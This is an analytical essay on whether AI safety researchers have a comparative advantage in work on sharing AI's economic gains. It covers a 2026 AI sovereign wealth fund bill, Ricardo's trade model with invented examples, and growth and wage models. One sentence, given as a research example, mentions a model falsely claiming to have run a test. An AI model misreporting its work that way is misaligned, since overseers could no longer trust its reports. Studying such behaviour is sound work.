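# What AI safety researchers can add to work on sharing the economic gains from AI

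## The question and the people it concerns

AI safety researchers try to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Their central technical problem is alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Economists and policymakers have done most of the work on a separate issue, which is who receives the money that AI earns. If alignment proves easy, some of the people now working on AI safety could turn to this issue instead, and the question is what they would bring to it that economists and policymakers lack.

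### Why alignment leaves the sharing of gains open

Suppose an insurance company replaces its claims department with a perfectly aligned AI system, one that settles claims honestly, follows its instructions and never does anything its operators would object to. Handling claims now costs the insurer a tenth of what it used to. Who gets the saving doesn't depend on the system's behaviour, so even flawless alignment work on it would not change the split. If insurers compete hard, customers get much of the saving through lower premiums. If only one developer sells a model good enough for the job, it can charge the insurer nearly the whole saving, and the money goes to the developer's shareholders. The state gets a share of whatever profits it manages to tax. The former claims staff get whatever their next jobs or unemployment benefits pay.

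Some people use "alignment" for something more ambitious, an AI that acts for the good of humanity as a whole. Such an AI would presumably share the gains fairly without anyone having to study taxation. But companies mostly train models to do tasks, because customers pay for tasks and people can usually tell a good answer from a bad one. Nobody has comparable training data for a just distribution of income, and people disagree about what one would look like. Somebody would have to choose which version of fairness the system pursues, which again means deciding how the gains should be shared. An AI that just follows instructions will probably help with the analysis, but it will also help the companies' tax lawyers, and legislators would still have to be willing to pass the tax.

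A more speculative argument concerns timing. Most people now get their share of what the economy produces by working, and they have some say in the terms because employers need their labour and governments need their taxes. If AI did most of the work, they would have less say, and a generous payment scheme might lapse once the people funding it needed nothing from the people receiving it. The usual comparison is with states that live off oil and neglect their citizens. Norway doesn't fit that pattern. Going by figures in the British magazine Prospect, its oil fund manages well over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 per citizen. But Norway was a working democracy before it found oil, so the example may mainly show that it helps to have the institutions in place before the money arrives.

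How much weight a safety researcher should give these concerns depends heavily on *p*, the chance that alignment succeeds without any further help. Work on distribution is useful mainly if alignment succeeds, since after a catastrophe there may be little left to share. Extra work on alignment can help only in the remaining 1 − *p* of cases. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected value of distribution work grows by a factor of 1.8, while the room for alignment work to help shrinks to a fifth, so the ratio between them shifts ninefold toward distribution. This calculation doesn't give the starting ratio. Someone who thinks that averting a catastrophe is worth a thousand times as much as a fairer tax system would still choose alignment work after a ninefold shift. Alignment would also have to be easy for every developer that matters, including the careless ones, and a perfectly obedient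 system is still dangerous in the hands of a criminal or a would-be dictator.

### What counts as a distribution question

The larger the economic gains from AI, the more it matters how they are shared. AI safety researchers tend to use transformative AI as their benchmark, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition depends only on AI's effects, so a model that outperforms every living mathematician is not transformative until production, work and incomes shift on that scale. A less impressive system that took over most office work might well qualify. The Industrial Revolution took generations, but many people in AI safety expect a comparable change within years or a couple of decades, an expectation that only some economists share.

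Distribution questions concern who receives the income and wealth that AI generates, and which taxes, transfers, ownership rules or company commitments would change that. Common Dreams reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for taxes on AI to help pay for universal healthcare, which would combine a tax with a transfer. A developer's promise to give away part of its profits is a company commitment. Borders also matter, because an American scheme that pays only Americans does nothing for a call-centre worker in Manila who lost their job to an American model.

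The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would give the government half-ownership of companies that take in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips inside them or advanced robotics. Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares. A firm with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the government, which would halve each existing owner's portion. If it later issued more, for instance to pay its staff, it would owe the government a matching number. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, and 5 per cent of the fund's value would be available each year for payments to citizens and for public services.

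The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would hold about $7 trillion at current valuations. Five per cent of that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each person in the United States. Prospect puts American workers' 2024 earnings at almost $12 trillion, so the payments would equal about 3 per cent of wages, too little to replace a lost salary unless the companies grow enormously. The bill also bars any payout that would require selling the fund's shares, and it is hard to see where the cash would come from while the companies pay little or nothing in dividends. Sanders said in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) that the public would lose nothing if the AI boom collapsed. That is true in that the public would have paid nothing for its shares,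 but the yearly payments would fall with the share price. Someone trained in public finance could find these problems without knowing how language models work.

Other parts of the bill do call for knowledge of AI. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and place directors on company boards, and its goals would include public safety, worker welfare and fair competition. The U.S. Senate text reserves one seat for someone experienced in developing, deploying or governing AI systems, and another for someone who has managed a pension fund, an endowment or something similar. It excludes anyone who worked for one of the taxed companies in the previous two years, which rules out many safety researchers.

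### The public debate in 2026

The Senate sent the bill to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and the tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later action. Mollenkamp, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections and take over in January 2027, but unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so Sanders would have to introduce this one again, and President Trump could veto it if it passed. Sanders plans several AI bills for next year, according to McQue (2026) in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR. The report mentions a ban on superintelligent AI but not the fund.

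Trump has also shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, though it is unclear exactly what he wants. When a reporter asked on 5 June whether the government might take such stakes, he replied "I did it with Intel", according to a transcript from the Senate Democrats. The government had acquired about a tenth of that chipmaker in 2025. In late September he ruled out nationalising the leading AI developers but said of buying into them, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5 per cent stake in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing one. In early December, Reuters, in *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, relayed a report that Trump had privately suggested taking a stake in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, but had not yet raised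 the idea with the company. His administration already holds shares in 41 businesses, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It made those deals one company at a time and without a vote in Congress, whereas Sanders wants a general law that includes a payout.

Either approach could affect safety as well as incomes, so safety researchers have reason to read the proposals closely even if they don't care about inequality. A government that owns a large block of AI shares has a reason to want the companies to prosper, and Prospect suggests that a 5 per cent stake might be a low price for OpenAI to pay for lighter regulation. Sanders's commission is meant to counter this, since its directors could put public safety ahead of profit. It is unclear whether they would do so when $1,000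 cheques depend on the share price.

### Who the AI safety community is

The AI safety community consists of researchers, forecasters, policy analysts and funders whose main concern is preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Many work for frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. Others work at non-profits, universities and government institutes. Some are trained economists.

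Technical alignment researchers spend most of their time on experiments. One might study a model that sometimes claims to have run a test it never ran. The researcher would build a few hundred situations in which the model is likely to do so, retrain it to stop, and then spend two days reading transcripts to find out whether the false claims have stopped or only become harder to spot. Another researcher might study the numbers inside the network for signs of what it is about to do. This work requires programming and experimental science, and has almost nothing in common with economic work such as estimating who bears a tax.

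Governance researchers come closer to work on sharing the gains. They read draft legislation, brief legislators' staff, compare a company's published safety policy with what it did at its last release, and write memos on topics such as export controls for chips. Many have a background in law or political science. They know how a bill moves through a legislature and whom to call about it, but the bills they know tend to cover testing, reporting and security, and include little about revenue.

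Forecasters write questions precise enough to settle later, put probabilities on the answers and revise those probabilities as news comes in. Some also model how quickly AI could advance once it does much of the research itself, or write year-by-year scenarios. Funders read applications, call referees and decide which groups can pay their staff for another year. They have a lot of influence on the present question for such a small group, because researchers often follow the grants. If a large foundation invited proposals on sharing the gains from AI, some researchers would start working on the subject fairly quickly.

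### People who belong to both camps

The line between safety researchers and economists is hard to draw because a few well-known people have ties to both groups. Anton Korinek, an economics professor at the University of Virginia, has written about growth, wages and taxation under very advanced AI and has worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute close to the safety community. Philip Trammell, also an economist, wrote a survey with Korinek on what growth theory implies about transformative AI and did much of his early work at an Oxford institute that studies how to do the most good. Tom Cunningham was an economist at OpenAI before he joined METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be.

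If these three count as safety people, the community looks well equipped. It already contains economists who have published on the subject, so the complaint about missing expertise is weaker, and advising the community to work on distribution amounts to telling it to continue. If they count as economists, the complaint stands, and one of the community's supposed strengths looks less special, because economists have thought about transformative AI without becoming alignment researchers. An argument can go wrong by counting Korinek as a safety researcher when it lists the safety community's strengths and as an economist when it lists what economists have overlooked.

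Sorting people by their main concern rather than their degrees works tolerably well. Cunningham falls inside the community because of his present employer, Korinek falls mostly outside it because of his research, and Trammell could go either way. These classifications matter little, because all three can already do the work. The people whose choice is in doubt are the interpretability researcher who last studied economics as an undergraduate, the governance analyst who knows chip controls but has never estimated what a benefit would cost, and the funder deciding whether to pay either of them to retrain. Korinek's example is mildly encouraging for them because it shows that one person can have both kinds of knowledge, but also mildly discouraging because they would be competing with people like him.

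The case that AI safety researchers have something to offer rests on three claims. First, they take seriously the possibility that AI will do most of the work in the economy, and have spent years thinking through scenarios like this. Second, they have experience in forecasting AI, which economic policy will need if it has to be ready before the changes come. Third, they have access to the frontier developers, as employees, former colleagues or friends of the people who will decide what those companies give away. The main objection is that most of them know little about economics or policymaking, which are the main skills needed for questions of distribution.

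## What comparative advantage means for a research community

Safety researchers can be useful on distribution questions without being better than economists at economics. Two people can gain by dividing work even when one is better at all of it, provided each takes the work they are relatively better at. This principle, called comparative advantage, is stricter than the everyday idea of playing to one's strengths.

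### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The English economist David Ricardo published the standard example of comparative advantage in 1817, in a chapter available online as Econlib's *On Foreign Trade*. In England, a shipment of cloth takes 100 workers a year to make, and a shipment of wine would take 120. In Portugal, the same cloth would take 90 workers and the wine takes 80. On the usual reading, Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it can produce more of each than England with the same time or resources. Portugal still gains by making only wine and trading it for English cloth, because it uses 80 workers to get cloth that would have taken 90. England also gains, because it uses 100 workers to get wine that would have taken 120.

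Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up by doing something. A party has a comparative advantage in a task when its opportunity cost is lower than the other party's, even if the other party is better at the task outright. Portugal gives up 90/80, or about 1.13, shipments of wine for each shipment of cloth it makes, because the same workers could have made that much wine. England gives up 100/120, or about 0.83, so it has the comparative advantage in cloth. With two goods, a lower opportunity cost for one means a higher opportunity cost for the other, so neither country can have the comparative advantage in both.

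The phrase "opportunity cost" came later, and historians still disagree about what Ricardo was trying to show. Bernhofen and Brown (2018), in *On the Genius Behind David Ricardo's 1817 Formulation of Comparative Advantage*, trace the reading of his four numbers as labour per unit of output to James Mill in 1821. Morales Meoqui (2023) thinks Ricardo used the numbers more narrowly, to show that the labour in two goods doesn't fix their relative value when they come from different countries. Neither point affects the modern arithmetic of comparative advantage.

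Ricardo applied comparative advantage to individuals in a footnote. If one man is a third better than another at making shoes but only a fifth better at making hats, both gain if he makes only shoes and the other makes only hats. Boudreaux works through a similar case, set on an island, in *Comparative Advantage*. In a month, Ann can gather 100 bunches of bananas or catch 200 fish, and Bob can gather 50 bunches or catch 50 fish. If both split their time evenly, together they get 75 bunches and 125 fish. If Bob only gathers bananas and Ann spends a quarter of her time on them, they still get 75 bunches but now catch 150 fish, without either of them working harder or learning anything new.

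Having a comparative advantage is therefore only weak evidence of skill. As Econlib points out in a teaching guide, a person can be completely unskilled at something and still have a comparative advantage in it, so long as everyone else would give up more to do it. Any two groups whose relative abilities differ will each have a comparative advantage in something. It would be surprising if safety researchers had none on distribution questions, but it remains to be shown which tasks their advantage covers and whether those tasks are worth doing.

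Ricardo's conclusion also depends on capital staying at home. He wrote that if English investors had been willing to move their money to Portugal, it would have been best to make both goods there. Research funders face much lower barriers to moving money. A foundation can pay an economist as easily as a programmer, and once money moves freely, absolute advantage matters again, because the funder wants the most good work per dollar. Comparative advantage also appears in a better-known argument about a different question, whether people will still have work when AI is better at all of it.

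### Neglectedness and personal fit

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, borrowed the idea of comparative advantage from trade theory. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* also defines it by opportunity cost and applies it to groups as well as individuals, so we can ask what a research community's comparative advantage is. People confuse the idea with two others.

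Neglectedness is how few people work on a problem. It raises the value of the next piece of work but doesn't determine who should do it. Suppose nobody has studied how a public AI fund would pay people who have no bank account. The first good study would probably be valuable for that reason, but an expert in welfare payments should still write it rather than someone who studies the insides of neural networks. Neglectedness can outweigh comparative advantage, as Effective Altruism Concepts notes, because no efficient market steers people towards the most useful problems. If the welfare experts are all busy, a clumsy study by an outsider may be better than none. But if economists have neglected transformative AI, that is at least as good a reason to recruit economists as to retrain safety researchers.

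The other is personal fit. *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, defines it as how productive someone would be in a job over the long run, relative to the other people likely to take it. In its main example, Carlie would have 2 units of impact in research or 7 in outreach, while Dave would have 1 or 4. Each job has room for one person. Dave is half as good as Carlie at research and 57 per cent as good at outreach, so outreach suits him better. Yet he should do the research, because together they would then produce 8 units, compared with 6 if they swapped jobs.

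80,000 Hours uses "comparative advantage" slightly differently from economists, to mean the job in which a person would do the most good, allowing for coordination with others. This definition includes the value of each job, so a researcher's comparative advantage can change when the world's needs change. On the economists' definition, it changes only when somebody's relative productivity does. Safety researchers therefore won't acquire a comparative advantage in distribution, in the economists' sense, just because alignment turns out to be easy, though it may still be right for them to switch. People who confuse the two definitions can easily conclude otherwise.

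### A safety researcher and an economist

In an invented example, a safety researcher can produce either 10 units of alignment work or 4 units of distribution work in a year, and an economist can produce either 1 or 8. For each unit of distribution work, the safety researcher gives up 2.5 units of alignment work (10/4), and the economist gives up 0.125 (1/8). Because the economist gives up a twentieth as much, the economist has the comparative advantage in distribution, and the safety researcher has it in alignment.

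If alignment proves easy, each of them can still produce the same amounts in a year, so the two opportunity costs are still 2.5 and 0.125. Even if easier problems doubled everyone's alignment output, both costs would double, and one would still be 20 times the other. But the value of alignment work would fall. When a unit of alignment work is worth as much as a unit of distribution work, the safety researcher's year is worth 10 in alignment and 4 in distribution. If the value of alignment work halves, the comparison is 5 against 4, and the safety researcher should still work on alignment. The safety researcher should switch to distribution only when a unit of alignment work is worth less than 0.4 of a unit of distribution work.

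The economist should leave distribution only if a unit of alignment work is worth more than 8 units of distribution work. If it is worth between 0.4 and 8 units, each should stay in their own field. If it is worth less than 0.4, both should work on distribution. The safety researcher is half as productive there as the economist and has no comparative advantage in it, but would still produce more value there than in alignment.

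### Dividing the work more finely

"Distribution work" is a broad label, and splitting it into narrower tasks changes the result. Suppose it consists of two tasks. The first is describing AI scenarios, meaning what AI could do by when and what the economy would then look like. The second is designing taxes. The yearly outputs are again invented, and they use new units, so they don't have to add up to the earlier 4 and 8.

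| | Alignment | AI scenarios | Tax design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Economist | 1 | 3 | 8 |

For each unit of scenario work, the safety researcher now gives up 1/6 of a unit of tax design, while the economist gives up 8/3, or about 2.7 units. The safety researcher therefore has a comparative advantage in scenarios. If the two divide the distribution work that way for a year, they produce 6 units of scenarios and 8 of tax design. If they swap tasks, they produce only 3 and 1. The safety researcher would keep this advantage even if the economist were better at scenarios. Producing 2 units of scenarios a year instead of 6, the safety researcher would give up half a unit of tax design for each, still far less than the economist's 2.7.

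The table also includes alignment, however. To produce one unit of scenario work, the safety researcher gives up 10/6, or about 1.7, units of alignment work, while the economist gives up only 1/3. The economist therefore has the comparative advantage in scenarios relative to alignment, even though the earlier comparison is also correct. Trade economists handle this by ordering goods by relative productivity, in what Autor (2015), in *Ricardian Models of Trade*, calls a chain of comparative advantage. He notes that the same mathematics works with tasks in place of goods and groups of workers in place of countries. The safety researcher is 10 times as productive as the economist in alignment, twice as productive in scenarios and an eighth as productive in tax design. Alignment is therefore at one end of the chain and tax design at the other. Scenarios are in the middle, and who should do them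 depends on the value of the other work each person could do.

Suppose someone has to produce one unit of scenario work. The safety researcher would need two months, enough time for about 1.7 units of alignment work. The economist would need four months, enough for about 2.7 units of tax design. The safety researcher should do it if a unit of alignment work is worth less than 1.6 units of tax design. This condition is much easier to meet than the 0.4 threshold in the coarser example, though the units aren't quite the same. So a safety researcher might be right to spend two months on a scenario for a tax economist even when leaving alignment altogether wouldn't make sense.

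The three columns could be divided further. Scenario work, for example, could be split into estimating when AI will be able to do a bookkeeper's job, which probably favours the safety researcher, and estimating what then happens to bookkeepers' pay, which probably favours the economist. Anyone who keeps dividing tasks will eventually find one that suits the group they had in mind from the start. So nobody can check a claim that safety researchers have a comparative advantage in "AI and inequality" until someone names the task and says what those researchers would otherwise be doing.

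Policymakers complicate things further, because with three groups it is no longer enough to compare them two at a time. Autor takes an example from a 1961 paper by Jones in which the United States, Britain and Europe each make one of three goods:

| Labour needed per unit | United States | Britain | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Linen | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Wool | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the United States makes linen, Britain grows corn and Europe makes wool. No two of them would gain by swapping products, but together they would do better if the United States switched to corn, Britain to wool and Europe to linen. Similarly, a safety researcher, an economist and a legislator's adviser could each compare themselves correctly with the other two, one at a time, and all still be in the wrong job.

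Deardorff's *The General Validity of the Law of Comparative Advantage* proves a version of the principle for any number of goods, but it holds only on average across all goods and can fail for any particular one. In a later lecture, *Sources and Implications of Comparative Advantage*, Deardorff concedes that the result is almost no help in deciding where to move resources and doesn't tell a country what its comparative advantage is. A research community would like to know its own comparative advantage, so the theory is more useful to it for exposing bad arguments than for assigning people to jobs.

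### The argument in full

With the terms separated, the case for involving safety researchers looks like this:

1. Alignment proves easy for every developer that matters, so further alignment work adds little.
2. The sharing of the gains is still unsettled, and more work on it could change the outcome.
3. Distribution work includes some task in which safety researchers have a lower opportunity cost than economists and policymakers. The candidates are thinking through extreme AI scenarios, forecasting, and dealing with the frontier developers.
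4. Safety researchers can do this task and pass the results on, at a cost smaller than what the division of labour saves.
5. Economists and policymakers would not soon do the task just as well without them.
6. The task is worth more than anything else the same people could do with the time, including safety work other than alignment.

Therefore some safety researchers should spend at least part of their time on that task.

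Only premise 3 is about comparative advantage. Someone could accept it and still reject the conclusion, for instance because a government already employs enough people who understand AI (which would make premise 5 false) or because preventing criminal misuse of obedient AI systems is more urgent (premise 6). Someone could also reject premise 3 and still think safety researchers should switch, as in the two-task example, where alignment work lost so much value that they had nothing better to do. But that argument would apply equally to anyone else whose work had lost its value, and it gives no reason to expect safety researchers to add something that economists lack.

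The whole question assumes premise 1, and premise 6 depends on the current value of alignment work, for which nobody has a reliable figure. Premise 4 deserves more attention than it gets. Safety researchers may well understand AI scenarios better than most tax economists do, but that understanding does little for tax policy unless they can put it into a form that a tax economist can use.

### Where the model fails for research

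In Ricardo's example, countries make cloth and wine separately and then trade them. Research on taxing AI is more like a single product that needs several ingredients. 80,000 Hours illustrates this by multiplying the contributions instead of adding them, so the result is zero if either contribution is zero. A well-designed tax is of little use if it assumes an AI economy that could never exist, as is a vivid scenario that no legislator can act on.

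The need for inputs can even reverse who should do what. In an example from Deardorff's lecture, cars require steel and cloth requires wool. One country needs less labour than the other to assemble cars, but four times as much to make steel. It exports cars if it can import the steel, but if it has to make its own, it exports cloth and imports cars. In research, a scenario that an economist can take from somebody else is like the imported steel. Suppose a tax proposal needs one unit of scenario work and one of tax design. With the figures in the three-task table, the safety researcher would need 14 months to do both parts and the economist five and a half. If the safety researcher writes the scenario in two months and the economist designs the tax in one and a half, the total is three and a half months, two fewer than the economist would need alone. If explaining their work to each other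 takes more than two months of their combined time, the economist should write the whole proposal alone.

The examples also treat every unit of work as equally valuable, however many people produce it. In reality, the first careful analysis of a tax on AI companies might change a bill, while the tenth will probably have little effect. If a unit of alignment work were worth only 0.3 of a unit of distribution work, the first safety researchers to switch would be right to do so. Each switch would make further distribution work slightly less valuable and the remaining alignment work slightly more valuable, until the ratio returned to 0.4 and people should stop switching. One person's move hardly affects either value in a large field, as 80,000 Hours observes, but if several hundred people read the same essay and drew the same conclusion, too many could switch.

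The right choice also depends on what other people choose to do. In the example of Carlie and Dave, if Dave insists on doing outreach and only one person can do it, Carlie should do research, even though she is better at outreach than Dave and her research is worth only 2. Similarly, a safety researcher should be more willing to write about the economics of AI if economists refuse to work on it, and less willing if many of them are taking it up.

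People also learn, and comparative advantage can disappear without anyone getting worse at anything. In Ricardo's example, Portugal stops exporting wine after England discovers a better way to make it, even though nothing has changed in Portugal. Suppose the economist spends a year reading about AI and doubles their scenario output from 3 to 6 units. The safety researcher still has a comparative advantage in scenarios over tax design, but spending two months on a scenario now saves the economist only two months instead of four. This is worthwhile only if a unit of alignment work is worth less than 0.8 units of tax design, half the earlier figure. Safety researchers can learn too, and one who took a serious course in public finance might fairly quickly double their tax design output from 1 unit to 2. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to ask which skills will be scarce in several years'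 time. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because many other people will be reacting to the same shortage.

The hardest problem is that nobody can measure the output. In trade, producers can use prices to decide what to make without calculating an opportunity cost, but AI scenarios have no unit price. As a substitute, 80,000 Hours suggests asking employers how much better a candidate is than the next-best one, and what the next-best one would do instead. Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, and a colleague called Matt once made a similar comparison when each was deciding whether to run the organisation or take a well-paid job and help fund it. They judged that Todd would be the better manager and Matt the higher earner, so Todd became chief executive. That worked because there were only two jobs and two people, who knew each other. A funder comparing several hundred safety researchers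 with the economics profession doesn't have those advantages.

Rough guesses about people's output may be good enough to establish who has the comparative advantage but still leave a funder with very little idea whether anyone should change jobs. In the two-task example, suppose each of the four outputs could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In the least favourable case, the safety researcher would give up 0.625 units of alignment work for each unit of distribution work, and the economist would give up 0.5, so the economist would still have the comparative advantage in distribution work. But the point at which the safety researcher should switch could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1.6.

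## Taking transformative AI seriously

Safety researchers can most obviously claim a comparative advantage in thinking through extreme AI scenarios. According to this claim, economists treat AI as an ordinary tool, like a better spreadsheet that lets each accountant handle more clients, while safety researchers consider systems that could replace nearly all human work, including the accountant's. A policy designed for AI as an ordinary tool could fail if AI replaces most workers. Retraining accountants as financial advisers, for example, does little good if AI also gives better financial advice.

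The claim supports moving into distribution work only if economists reason this way, if changing the assumption changes who gets what, and if economists wouldn't soon change it themselves.

### Four alleged errors

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2025 essay that studying economics makes people "dumber" about future AI. He meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as a bundle of chips, software, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company or learning a new skill. He blamed four textbook ideas. Some of the readers who replied were economists.

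Byrnes began with the words "labour" and "capital". He argued that economics students learn to count anything that isn't a human worker as capital, so they put AGI in the same category as an injection-moulding machine. But AGI would behave more like a workforce, he said, because it could look for work and learn new jobs without anyone redesigning it. Jakub Growiec, an economics professor who works on growth, agreed. He prefers to divide inputs into hardware, which does physical work, and software, which processes information, so that an accountant's thinking and a language model's output both count as software. Other readers answered that economists have more than two categories. One suggested treating AI as something like human capital, the skills that people build up through training. Another quoted Tyler Cowen, an economist whom Byrnes had criticised by name, as saying that AI is partly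 an increase in labour, partly in capital and partly in productivity. The same reader thought that most economists don't expect AI to have the abilities Byrnes described. Byrnes replied that he was complaining about economists who had never considered AGI, not about those who think it would change everything but isn't coming soon.

Byrnes next challenged the idea of equilibrium, in which a price settles where supply meets demand. A growing population doesn't make labour worthless in the long run, because people keep finding new things for workers to do. Manufactured goods such as solar panels get cheaper as companies make more of them and learn how. AGI would combine the two effects. The more of it companies built, the cheaper it would get, and they would never run out of profitable work for it, so they would build still more. Byrnes concluded that its price would never settle. A reader objected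 that a market can clear at every moment while prices and quantities go on changing, and that economists study growing economies all the time. The objection is correct, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's point about speed. The two also disagreed, without giving numbers, about how much shortages would limit that speed. The reader expected chips and electricity to hold growth back, since an economy can expand only as fast as its scarcest input allows. Byrnes expected AGI to design its way around such shortages, and pointed out that a human brain runs on sugar, water and oxygen.

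Byrnes also thinks that economists rely too much on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. A cheap new technology can transform daily life but hardly affect GDP if regulation keeps everything else expensive. The reader who had defended equilibrium accepted that GDP leaves out free services such as Wikipedia, but thought that a technology able to remake many industries would show up in it. Economists have complained about GDP for decades, so they are hardly unaware of the problem, but it does matter for policy design. A law that began paying citizens once GDP growth reached 10 per cent might never pay anyone, even if most office workers had lost their jobs.

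The last alleged error is to consider trade but not force. Introductory courses teach that two parties can both gain by trading, as Portugal and England do in Ricardo's example. But a much stronger party may gain more by killing the weaker one and taking its property. Byrnes expects AGI to amount to a new species, faster and more numerous than humans, so he asks what its motives would be and who would hold power. Even if alignment proves easy, a government with an obedient AI workforce might find it cheaper to seize a pension fund's shares than to pay the dividends. Safety researchers are probably quicker than tax economists to consider that risk.

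One reader called the essay needlessly uncharitable and pointed to a growing group of economists who do take transformative AI seriously. Byrnes apologised for the tone and said he would change "dumber" to "worse". An economist supported him and blamed professional pride. This economist said that for 200 years the profession had rightly told a worried public that machines lead to better jobs, and that it had come to treat that record as a law of nature.

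The evidence on both sides is mainly anecdotal. Byrnes's best example was Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Byrnes said that Acemoglu had assumed, without discussing it, that nobody would invent techniques far beyond the language models of the day. Byrnes considered the assumption defensible but wanted it stated at the start. Such examples show that some prominent economists leave AGI out, but not that economics courses are the cause. Byrnes conceded that he might be wrong about the courses, and said that plenty of computer scientists and neuroscientists make the same mistake about AGI.

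### What gets published

Economists who take the scenario seriously also have trouble publishing their work. Growiec says that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups and editors avoid risks, so a small change to an established model is easy to publish but may be irrelevant or misleading. He and Klaus Prettner wrote a paper on economic growth and the risk that AI wipes out humanity. Editors rejected it seven times without sending it to reviewers. When a journal finally sent it out, one reviewer complained that the probabilities were subjective and had no empirical support. Growiec answered that nobody can measure how often humanity goes extinct, and that the paper's case for spending more on prevention holds in most circumstances even if the probability is very small. He added that empirical work on AI is always out of date, because people are already using the next generation of models by the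 time economists have data on the last.

Growiec is one author describing one paper, which was about extinction rather than wages. Another researcher replied that he had got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review, after many rejections. But if Growiec is even partly right, safety researchers have an advantage even without better insight, because few of them need economics journals for their careers. They can publish a scenario that a young economist might put off until after tenure. In *Economists, mobilize*, METR researcher joelbkr mentions tenured professors at top departments who agree in private that AI calls for wartime urgency.

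Tom Cunningham, the METR economist, argued in September 2025 that economists and AI researchers both have blind spots. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits to one of his own, having worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything humans can. He expects his economist friends to find his conclusions obviously wrong and his AI friends to find them obviously right. The argument needs checking, but if he is right about their reactions, neither group has much reason to check it.

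Cunningham's argument uses only standard economics. Suppose there are 100 million AI systems, each able to do any job a person can, and their number doubles every year. In the usual model, in which workers receive two-thirds of income, doubling the labour supply raises output by about 59 per cent. (His draft gives the rise as a third, which understates his case.) The extra output pays for more capital, and soon output is doubling every year too. Slow adoption wouldn't hold growth back for long. Suppose businesses close only 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and possible output each year (a half-life of 20 years). After five doublings, possible output is 32 times its starting level, so 3.5 per cent of the gap is more than the whole original economy. Growth stops only when land, energy or minerals run short.

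This calculation makes Byrnes's diagnosis look weaker, because an economist got an explosive result from a textbook model by changing one assumption. Some economists object that production has bottlenecks, which are tasks that hold up everything else until someone finishes them. Cunningham replies that if only humans can do those tasks, AGI hasn't arrived yet. That is true by definition, but it makes his conclusion less useful for planning for the years before AI can do the last of these tasks.

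### How the gains divide between workers and owners

Cunningham's calculation is about the size of the economy. How income divides between workers and the owners of capital depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital, here including AI, can replace labour in production. Economists often write output *Y* as a function of capital *K* and labour *L* in which this elasticity, σ, stays constant:

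*Y* = [*aK*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ]¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = 1 − 1/σ

The number *a* sets the weight of capital. If competition means that each worker and each machine earns what the last one of its kind added to output, the ratio of capital income to labour income is *a*/(1 − *a*) times (*K*/*L*)ʳ.

Suppose labour's share of income starts at 60 per cent, so the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, and capital per worker then rises a thousandfold. With an elasticity of 1.5, *r* is 1/3. The cube root of 1,000 is 10, so the ratio rises to 6.7 and labour's share falls to about 13 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1. The ratio falls to 0.00067, and labour's share rises to about 99.9 per cent. The same formula gives output and wages:

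| Elasticity | Labour's share afterwards | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 1.7 times as high | 2.8 times as high |
| 1 | 60% | 16 times as high | 16 times as high |
| 1.5 | 13% | 97 times as high | 21 times as high |

So someone can accept that AI will bring an enormous increase in capital and still not know whether workers will get nearly everything or a small slice, or which outcome to fear. Workers have the smallest share in the last row, but their wages also rise most there. Someone worried about poverty should prefer the last row, while someone worried about the political power of the very rich should probably prefer the first.

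Some rows are more plausible than others. With an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in capital would reduce the return on each unit to about one 360,000th of its original level, so investors would stop long before building that much. With an elasticity of 1.5, the return would fall only to about a fifth. Economists routinely estimate this kind of elasticity, but past data come from machines such as tractors and office computers, which may be a poor guide to AI.

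### Wages when machines can do every task

A constant elasticity can also mislead, because it leaves out the possibility that machines become able to do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models that case by dividing all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. At any moment, either machines or people can do the tasks below a certain threshold, and only people can do the tasks above it. The threshold rises exponentially as computing improves. The tasks complement each other, so extra output from one is of little use without the others. In the main simulations, the elasticity between tasks is 0.5.

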